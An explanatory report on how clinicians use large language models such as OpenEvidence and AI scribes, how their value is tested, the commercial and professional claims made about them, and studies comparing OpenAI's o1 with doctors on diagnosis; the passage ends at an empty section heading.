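# Large language models in clinical practice: the claims made for them and the evidence of their value

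## What are large language models used for in clinics, and how is their value tested?

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to text with text of its own. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Doctors and nurses use these models, directly or through medical software, to write up visits, look up treatments, summarize long records, draft replies to patients and get advice on particular cases.

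A large language model learns by predicting text. Developers run it over a text, have it predict each next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), and adjust its internal numbers after each miss. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Unreal!", which may break into "Un", "real" and "!". A finished model writes its reply in the same way, token by token and with some chance in the choice, so the same question can bring two different answers.

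This procedure does not guarantee that a sentence is true. A hallucination is content that a model states as fact without support from its source. An omission is the absence of something that belonged in the text. Published rates of both depend heavily on what researchers count. If a model writes ten clinical notes of 40 statements each, and five of the notes each contain one invented statement, the hallucination rate is 1.25% when counted by statement and 50% when counted by note.

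### What clinicians do with models

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. In the United States the note also justifies the bill, because insurers pay more for complex visits. Coding intensity means how complex, and therefore how highly paid, a clinic's billed visits are. If a clinic used to bill 40 in every 100 visits at a higher level and now bills 45, its coding intensity has risen, even if its patients are no sicker.

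Retrieval-based clinical tools answer medical questions by searching the medical literature and having a model write a response from what they find. Of these tools, OpenEvidence, an American product, comes up most often in the research. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an article for Austrian doctors, describes how the tool takes freely worded questions and links its answers to their sources.

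Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician on diagnosis, tests or treatment for a particular patient. It has become hard to distinguish from a reference work. A doctor named Long told The New York Times that he began by asking OpenEvidence factual questions and now regards it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

Large language models summarize patients' electronic charts, which have each grown to the size of *Moby-Dick*, according to Joel Gordon, a family physician quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. A doctor in an emergency department has minutes to get through one. Models also draft replies to patients' messages in online portals, for a clinician to edit.

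### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and early February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81% use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. However, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) shows that the 81% covers "any awareness or use". Of the doctors surveyed, 72% named at least one use, and another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The comparable figures are 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, which is still very fast growth for medicine.

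The survey also split use by task:

| Task for which physicians say they use AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
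| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

These are doctors' own reports, and the survey asked about AI in general, so the last row, for instance, may include software that reads scans without using a language model.

A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 analyzed OpenEvidence's logs. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and users submitted 270 million queries over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Gesund.at reports that monthly queries per active user rose from 18 to almost 40. The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million of the queries by purpose, and about 52% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%.

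Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) also reports that physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own. Such questions made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine, the highest share of any specialty, and 35% in the specialty with the lowest.

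One product's logs are a poor guide to overall use, though. If a doctor asks ChatGPT about puzzling cases and OpenEvidence about drug doses, OpenEvidence's logs will record only the questions about doses. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, the most commonly reported use was generating possible diagnoses, and the trainees' main tools were ChatGPT and the medical reference Amboss.

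### What usage figures cannot show

The number of US doctors who use OpenEvidence is also uncertain. Company representatives told NBC News, for *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, that roughly 650,000 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the profession, actively use the product, but the *JAMA* study found 556,200 physicians over its whole thirty months. The company has also estimated that 40% of US doctors use it daily, a figure repeated in AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. If physicians made up 58% of users in June 2026, as they did over the whole study, about 410,000 of them used it that month. That would put monthly use, rather than daily use, at roughly 40% of the profession.

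Clinicians counted as users of an AI tool may rarely use it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that half of the 329 clinicians in one network of emergency departments used an AI scribe at some point, but the scribe produced only about one note in twelve.

OpenEvidence (2026) argued in a July press release that popularity is a sign of quality, citing a Stanford-Harvard study in which physicians chose its product more often than all other chatbots combined. It reasoned that doctors train for a decade to apply evidence and can tell within a few queries whether a tool is good, and wrote that "physicians do not return to tools that fail them." About 90% of users return from one month to the next, as Jeannot (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence*, a commentary for Swiss doctors.

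This argument is somewhat persuasive for failures a doctor can see, such as a slow reply or advice that contradicts what she already knows. It is much weaker for failures she cannot see, and a doctor asking about a field outside her own is less likely to spot a wrong answer. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence's errors included a dangerously high drug dose and misread research. A working citation can make a wrong dose look correct. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also found that the product misinterpreted sources it cited accurately, but the review found only 11 studies of the product.

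The *JAMA* study examines how many doctors use AI and what they use it for, but not how it affects patients. Anupam Jena, its corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that information is limited on all three questions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform, as Jeannot points out. These ties are less worrying in a count of queries than they would be in a measure of accuracy. Jeannot's more troubling observation is that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and exam questions, while doctors mostly ask about treatment.

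### Six kinds of evidence, from lightest to heaviest

Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a urinary infection. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic for such infections, strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding, so she needs a different drug. Suppose also that a company sells a model that advises on these prescriptions. What would show that clinics should buy it?

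**Exam questions.** The easiest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or cases on which researchers score and compare models. MedQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Here the question describes the woman in three lines and offers five drugs, and the model picks a safe one. This shows that the model can produce the relevant fact when a question prompts it, but not whether it would have raised the danger unprompted. The model may also have seen the question before, since public benchmarks can end up in the text that developers train on, which McKinney and colleagues call contamination. Exam scores have also reached the maximum. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported 100% on MedQA in September. A model that does well on exams may do less well on open-ended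 tasks. In a *Nature Medicine* study that eMarketer summarises in *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on licensing questions and 62.6% on open-ended medical conversations. The two tests use different scoring, so the gap is only suggestive.

A **vignette** is a written patient case in which no living patient's care depends on the answer. It might give a page of history for a woman taking nine medicines, including warfarin, and the model has to recommend what to do. A good answer shows that the model can pick out the relevant fact and act on it, but the person who wrote the case has already decided which facts to include. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by starting from questions that came up in real care. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts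 evaluate clinical AI tools on such questions and released a public benchmark called Real-POCQi.

Researchers can test a model on past records of real patients. For example, they might take the charts of 1,000 older patients with urinary infections, cut each one off at the moment of prescribing, and run the model on what is left. The model has to notice when a patient takes warfarin, which can cause bleeding when combined with some antibiotics, even if the drug appears only in a cardiologist's letter from 2019. A good result shows that the model can handle records as they are, but the scoring can mislead. If the cut comes too late, the chart may include a blood test that someone ordered because of the bleeding, which reveals the answer. And if only 5% of the patients take warfarin, a model that never warns about it is right 95% of the time but misses every patient in danger. A larger limitation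 is that no clinician saw the advice, so nobody knows whether it would have changed a prescription. Running the model on current patients without showing clinicians the output avoids some of the scoring problems but not this limitation.

**Randomised studies of clinicians on test cases.** A randomised trial assigns people or clinics by chance to use a tool or not, so that other differences tend to even out. Suppose 200 doctors prescribe for the woman on paper, half of them with the model, and 80 of the 100 with it choose a safe drug, compared with 70 of the 100 without it. Researchers often report such a result as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not, which here gives 80/20, or 4, with the model and 70/30, or 2.33, without it. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 2.33, or 1.71, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The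 doctors with the model were 14% more likely to choose a safe drug (80 against 70), but it is easy to misread the odds ratio as meaning they were 71% more likely.

The same design can expose harm. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and false reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. If researchers make the model recommend the dangerous antibiotic to 50 doctors and 20 prescribe it, the rate of false reliance is 40%, though some of the 20 might have made the same mistake without the model. A good result on test cases shows that the model improves decisions about written cases, but not what doctors do when they have a full waiting room and nobody has asked them to look at the screen.

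**Trials in live care with process measures.** The company now tests its model in working clinics by randomly assigning 4,000 older patients to visits with or without it. Reviewers grade every prescription without knowing which visits used the model. The grades are a process measure, meaning a measure of how clinicians gave care. If 92% of prescriptions are appropriate with the model and 88% without it, clinicians are using it between phone calls and prescribing better. Patients may still be no better off, because most urinary infections clear up on any suitable drug, few of these patients take warfarin, and too many warnings could push doctors towards less effective antibiotics.

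**Trials with patient outcomes.** A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, treatment failure, hospital admission or death. In a hypothetical trial, 100 of the 2,000 patients without the model enter hospital within 30 days (5%), compared with 80 of the 2,000 with it (4%). The model seems to have prevented one admission per 100 patients. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.3 fewer admissions per 100 to 0.3 more. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) Because the range includes zero, the trial has not shown whether the model keeps people out of hospital. As an odds ratio, the result is 0.79, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.07, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

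With 20,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 0.6 and 1.4 fewer admissions per 100, and the benefit would be clear. The need for so many patients is probably one reason few trials have measured patient outcomes. Another is that the most serious outcomes have many causes besides the software, so McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off between endpoints that are easy to attribute to a model and endpoints that matter more to patients.

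Even a clear result might not hold in other clinics, or hold for long. Developers keep changing their models, and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes continuous updating as a limitation of every study of that product. A two-year trial could show that patients did better with a version that is no longer sold.

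## What has been promised, and who gains from the promise?

Few of the boldest claims about medical AI rest on trials that measured patient outcomes. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla predicted at a 2024 conference that AI would soon make medical care almost free and multiply what each doctor can do five- to tenfold (Battelle, 2025, *Will AI Replace Doctors?*). Two years later he put his name to a different prediction, that doctors who supervise an AI will often make its work worse.

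### The argument that AI alone will beat doctors

The newer prediction appeared in *JAMA* in mid-August 2026, in the opinion essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Khosla wrote it with his son Neal; the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser; and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, where Emanuel teaches. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Both companies could sell more if regulators and insurers accepted care without a doctor.

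The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models already rival or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information out of a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because models keep improving while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
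4. So AI alone is likely to give the best care at these tasks, and will likely be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

The evidence on the five tasks comes mostly from test cases. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated how well Google's model AMIE drew out the patient's complaint, and 97% of the ratings were favourable, against 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay also cites a randomised trial, published in 2023, of real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice assistant reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, the trial had only 32 patients, and the assistant followed a dosing protocol, a much narrower job than the five tasks.

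The claim that doctors make AI perform worse is based on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone where humans were the stronger of the two, but worse than AI alone where AI was stronger. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. One explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to overrule a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Chess is also offered as evidence, because the best programs had overtaken the best teams of humans and programs by 2017.

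Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. If a model gets one case in 1,000 wrong, a doctor who catches that error but wrongly overrules two good answers makes the results worse. If the model gets 200 wrong, a doctor who catches half of those errors and wrongly overrules 40 good answers still cuts the errors to 140. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how accurate the model is with real patients and how well doctors choose when to overrule it. Emanuel's 99.9% is an illustration, and the figure he and his co-authors cite for o3 is 60%, though on hard cases.

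They concede that most of the evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, and that no current robot can deliver a baby. Emanuel told Southwick that a lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment is holding back real-world tests. The essay's last sentence, as quoted by epocrates, says its conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable", which is more careful than much of the reaction to it suggests.

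### What the critics grant and what they dispute

The American Medical Association responded to the essay in the same week. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also called medicine "an art" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising it. These objections do not really answer the essay's argument, which is about which kind of care works best, whatever it is called. If a model did treat chest pain better than physicians do, many patients might change their minds.

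The association has interests of its own. It represents the people whose work is in question, and in November 2026 it called for laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst*. That sits a little awkwardly with its insistence that doctors remain responsible for decisions. (It also wants AI companies to disclose performance data, which would help everyone.)

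Two academic physicians, Parsons and Rodman, make a better case for human responsibility. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but hold that someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result. No gain in accuracy refutes that argument, but it doesn't settle how much worse a patient's care may get before having an accountable human is no longer worth it.

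Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, questions the evidence. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he writes that hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by improving process measures, and have learned that better scores often do not bring better care. Four of the essay's five tasks are processes of this kind: taking a history, naming a diagnosis, choosing a test and following a guideline. He mentions a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure. Ranji's objection is probably the most serious, since it would stand even if every test result in the essay were correct. The cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar point on X, writing that the superiority of AI "remains unproven". Topol co-chairs a programme at Doximity, a rival of OpenEvidence,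 in which physicians check AI answers against their sources, so he too has a stake.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks the essay's central claim could be true and is surprised that anyone would rule it out. He is also unimpressed by appeals to the human touch. He guesses that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week on long conversations about the end of life, and that a nurse with a good bedside manner could have many of them. As for the authors' finances, he says that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome a rebuttal by someone without conflicts if the same rule applied to every such article. He is right that this essay is not unusual, but a common conflict of interest is still a reason to check which studies the authors chose and how they described them.

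Prasad's main complaint is that arguing about what AI will do helps nobody decide what to do in clinic tomorrow. This seems too hasty, because American students who started medical school in 2026 will graduate in 2030, and somebody has to decide now what to teach them.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, conceded more than the others. He wrote that AI, given "a curated set of facts", will often outperform humans in diagnosis and management, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubted that models could get those facts from patients, who often do not know what matters, and cited an Oxford study in which laypeople using a model did much worse than the model did on written cases. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) ends with a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who argue that the Oxford participants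 were passing on someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache" of a patient's life could be described to the model as a bad headache. The criticism is fair, although AMIE's high ratings also came from consultations with actors.

Their better evidence is a study of 461 real visits in which a model questioned the patient online before the doctor did. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the model's, even though the doctors had access to the model's. The use of real patients answers part of Wachter's objection, but the quality of a recommendation is a process measure, so Ranji's objection still applies.

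Emanuel and Baker-Butler are most persuasive when they describe the care that people get now. They write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older Americans living outside institutions receive drugs that geriatricians consider inappropriate for their age. A model does not have to be nearly perfect to improve on that. Delay also harms patients, so anyone who asks for trials before deployment should want those trials soon.

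### Malpractice, superintelligence and saved time

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said at WIRED Health in London on 16 April 2026 that a doctor who does not use at least one frontier model as a second opinion is "bordering on committing malpractice". Hoffman helped to fund OpenAI in its early days and co-founded Manas AI, which uses AI to discover drugs (Moneywise, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman says doctors who don't use AI*). Moneywise and Founded present the remark as one about difficult cases, but the sentence they quote is not limited to such cases.

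His claim was wrong about the law when he made it. Malpractice generally means harming a patient by falling below the standard that competent colleagues meet, and only 17% of doctors in the American Medical Association's survey from early 2026 said they used AI for help with diagnosis. He may turn out to be right that doctors ought to consult a model, but that depends on whether those who do make better decisions.

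Microsoft, which sells AI to hospitals, has preferred the phrase "medical superintelligence". It announced a diagnostic system in June 2025 under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* and presented further results in October 2026 under *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the best humans in practically every field. Microsoft's system, however, solved written cases, and the doctors it was first compared with had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Amit Chowdhry's article *OpenEvidence*, on that company's January 2026 funding round, later used the phrase in its headline for a product that looks up information.

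Companies that make AI scribes make a more modest promise, mainly to save time. When Microsoft launched its scribe Dragon Copilot in March 2025, it advertised a saving of five minutes per visit, a figure from a survey of clinicians who used its software. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, told hospitals that its product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, though somebody still has to read and correct the draft. Vendors also promise revenue, on the reasoning that a fuller note can justify a higher bill. That extra revenue comes at the insurer's expense, without necessarily helping patients.

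### From a paper to a headline

Large claims often start from careful research. *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* (Whatcott, 2026) traces one example. (Whatcott's consultancy sells advice on how to divide work between people and AI, so he too has a position to defend.) In spring 2026, researchers at Harvard and elsewhere published a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with two emergency physicians, all working from the written records of 76 past patients. They stated in the paper that they had tested only performance on text. Harvard's press release quoted one of the researchers urging caution about deployment, but otherwise reported only the favourable results. It left out that o1 had been no better than doctors at naming the diagnoses that are deadly to miss. The Guardian then called the study a "Harvard trial", and NPR reported in its headline that a model beat emergency doctors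 "at diagnosing patients", although neither the model nor the physicians in the comparison had seen the patients. Commentators read the study as support for Hoffman's remark, made two weeks before this coverage.

A claim can lose its qualifications without anyone lying, because press offices pick the best results and headlines have room for only about ten words. Much the same happened to the *JAMA* essay. In August, its title was a question and its text included the word "likely". In September, STAT published a version titled *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026). Editors often write such titles, and this one keeps the word "some".

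In a July 2026 press release claiming that physicians prefer its product, OpenEvidence called the Stanford-Harvard study behind the claim "independent". The same month, researchers from Stanford and Harvard released NOHARM, a test of how often AI tools give harmful advice, in which Doximity's assistant came first. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed Doximity's score and objected that the study was "not even peer-reviewed". The two announcements probably concern the same study. If so, OpenEvidence advertised the part it liked as independent science and dismissed the rest for lack of peer review.

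### OpenEvidence as a business

OpenEvidence is free for doctors, who can sign up without their hospital buying anything. Drug and device companies pay to advertise on it. Nadler told MedCity News, in *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026), that an advertisement appears for the few seconds the software takes to search for evidence and disappears when the answer arrives. He argued that doctors do not find this intrusive because they would have to wait anyway. Under its privacy policy, the company collects data on the topics clinicians look up and can use it to match advertisements to their specialty and interests.

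OpenEvidence mainly promises to save doctors time. eWeek's *'ChatGPT for Doctors' Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* quotes a release in which Nadler said that keeping up with ten leading journals and the changes to one specialty's guidelines would take nine hours of reading a day. He also stresses the company's partnerships with trusted publishers, including *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the American Medical Association. The association therefore supplies content to an AI company while also lobbying on how doctors should use AI.

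Investors describe OpenEvidence's promise in commercial terms. Michael Robinson of Craft Ventures, which took part in the January 2026 funding round, told MedCity News that drug companies spend $20–25 billion a year on digital advertising in the United States, and that more questions mean more advertising space. Morgan Cheatham of Breyer Capital, which Chowdhry lists as an investor, praised the way the product reaches doctors without going through hospitals. The company's valuation rose from $1 billion in February 2025 to $12 billion in January 2026, and *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) puts it at $15 billion in October 2026.

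The research firm Sacra estimates on its page *OpenEvidence* that the company's annualised revenue was $300 million in July 2026, twice the figure at the end of 2025. About 700,000 people use the service each month and ask almost 40 questions each, so the revenue comes to roughly $430 per user per year, or 90 cents per question.

None of this shows that advertisers influence the answers, and Nadler says that advertising and answers are always separate. But drug companies presumably pay 90 cents a question because they expect the advertisements to affect what doctors prescribe, however good the answer that follows. Nadler's company also earns more when doctors ask more questions, whether or not the answers help patients. It does have a strong reason to avoid mistakes that doctors would notice, since they could easily leave.

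MedCity News gives two accounts of the company's user numbers. It reports in one place that 757,000 doctors had signed up by early 2026, and in another that more than 757,000 clinicians were using the tool regularly. The second account is very unlikely to be right, because the company's logs show fewer active users than that even in June, after months of growth.

Competition has made the marketing more aggressive. Doximity sells its assistant to health systems under paid contracts, more than 150 of them by Lazarus's count. It sued OpenEvidence, accusing it of promoting itself with false claims, and OpenEvidence sued Doximity, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*. The companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*), so no court will decide whose claims were true.

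### The error rate that Texas challenged

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. The office wrote in its press release that its investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive.

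If reviewers check a sample of summaries against the patients' charts and find no severe hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million, so it had enough to check, but a person or a program would still have to recognise each error. The figure also means little until the company says what it counts and what makes an error severe.

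For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain what any accuracy measure in its advertising means and how the company calculated it, or to have an independent auditor back the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and limitations, including possible injury to patients from wrong output. The company told the HIPAA Journal that Texas can end the agreement after one year.

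The company paid no penalty and denied any wrongdoing. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company maintains its rate was accurate and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The company also said, with some justification, that the industry had no agreed way to classify hallucinations by risk. Because the parties settled, no court tested the rate, and outsiders still don't know the true figure. A week earlier, Pieces had raised $25 million, with two health systems among the main investors, so hospital groups can have a financial stake in this kind of software while their patients depend on it.

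There seems to have been no later legal action over an advertised hallucination rate. The closest case is a suit that Pennsylvania announced in May 2026 against a company whose chatbots allegedly posed as licensed doctors (AI Productivity, *Pennsylvania Sues AI Company for Chatbots That Claimed to Be Licensed Doctors*). It is much easier to prove that a chatbot falsely claimed a licence than that an advertised error rate is wrong.

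### An earlier promise: Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s, after a long publicity campaign about what its Watson technology would do for medicine, IBM sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, partly on invented patients. In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in STAT that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. By then MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had shelved a separate Watson project after spending about $62 million, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business. Watson for Oncology ranked treatments according to what the Memorial Sloan Kettering specialists had taught it, and it needed more training for each additional cancer. A large language model can respond to questions that nobody prepared it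 for, so Watson's failure is weak evidence that current models will fail. But current models are harder to test fully, because a hospital could test Watson on every cancer it covered but can't list every question a large language model might be asked.

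## Do models diagnose better than doctors in tests?

In most recent tests on written cases, models have diagnosed better than doctors, often by a wide margin. The margin depends on which doctors took part, what they could look up, and how much of the work others had done before the test began. The two most prominent results appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026. One came from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, and the other from Microsoft.

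### Five sets of written cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. In five, they gave o1-preview, a version from September 2024, written cases that doctors had mostly attempted in earlier studies.

| Test | o1-preview | Doctors without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 143 published puzzle cases: right diagnosis somewhere in the list | 78% | Lower, on the 101 cases with a doctors' score |
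| 20 teaching cases in four stages: perfect score for written reasoning | 78 of 80 answers | 28 of 80 (senior doctors), 16 of 72 (doctors in training) |
| 5 cases on treatment and next steps: median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases: median score | 97% | 74% |
| 5 primary care cases: estimating the probability of a disease | About as good as GPT-4 | Much more scattered |

The puzzle cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints each one with an expert's reasoning and the final diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on such cases since the 1950s. The model put the right diagnosis first in 52% of the puzzle cases. It also proposed nearly the same next tests as the patient's doctors in 87.5% of the cases where the choice of next test was relevant.

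Because these cases are public, o1-preview's training data may have included some of them. Brodeur and colleagues compared its results on cases from before and after the date when that data ended. It got 79.8% of the earlier cases right and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, these percentages imply only about 34 later cases, so the check could have missed a moderate amount of memorisation. The model is less likely to have been trained on the six diagnostic cases, which have never been public. On those, it scored an estimated 20 percentage points higher than doctors using ordinary references, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 points lower to 41 points higher. It probably did better than the doctors, but six cases are too few to be sure.

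The gap was largest on treatment and next steps, where the model scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. Graders gave points for items on a prepared list, which tends to favour longer answers, and doctors in a study may not write down everything they would do. This could explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it, because GPT-4, OpenAI's older model, also writes at length and scored only 42%.

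On the teaching cases, the researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones that can kill a patient if a doctor overlooks them. o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. This is arguably the result that matters most to patients, and it has no clear winner. (It rests on 18 cases, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.)

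According to the paper's abstract, the model outperformed "a baseline of hundreds of physicians" in all experiments. This slightly overstates the results. Of those physicians, 492 took only the probability test, in which o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4. On the six unpublished cases, o1-preview's lead fell just short of statistical significance.

### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

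The sixth experiment used the records of real patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, explain the method in more detail. They drew a random sample of people who came to Beth Israel's emergency department over two weeks and whom the hospital then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. For each patient they took the record as it stood at three points:

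1. At triage, when a nurse decides how soon the patient needs to see a doctor. The record held age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency doctor's assessment, which added the history, physical examination, blood tests, imaging reports and the doctor's own reasoning.
3. On admission, when the ward or intensive care team had written its own history, examination, assessment and plan.

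At each point, two OpenAI models (o1 and GPT-4o) and two doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, though many accounts of the study wrongly describe them as emergency physicians.

Two more physicians read each patient's full record, including later visits, to determine the correct diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. A 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. To hide differences in writing style, the researchers had first put all the lists into one format and used a separate language model to spell out abbreviations. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or a model, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

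| Record supplied | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with two doctors on the cases of 76 real patients. At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the doctors diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients. The differences were statistically significant at triage and at the next point tested, but not at admission.

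Nobody had tidied these records for the test, which makes the result more impressive than a high score on published puzzles. Slashdot quotes Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, as concluding that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The data support him as far as reading records goes. Triage is the fairest comparison, because the records at the two later points already contained a treating doctor's opinion, and anyone could score well by agreeing with it. The model's lead was largest at triage, so this problem with the later comparisons doesn't weaken the main finding.

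Other limits matter more. The study compared o1 with only two doctors, both from one hospital, so it is weak evidence about doctors in general. At the second point, the two doctors' scores were nine percentage points apart, almost as large a gap as that between the better doctor and o1. Every patient was ill enough to be admitted, but most people who visit an emergency department go home, so the experiment can't show how often o1 would suggest a frightening disease to somebody with a minor one. The scorers agreed on the exact score only 54% of the time before they settled their differences. They were also authors of the study. One of them, Rodman, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, and another author works for Microsoft. These ties are less of a worry because the scoring was blind.

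The earlier version called the model's abilities "superhuman" in its title and most of its conclusions. The *Science* version does not use the word, though the emergency results hardly changed.

### What the headlines added

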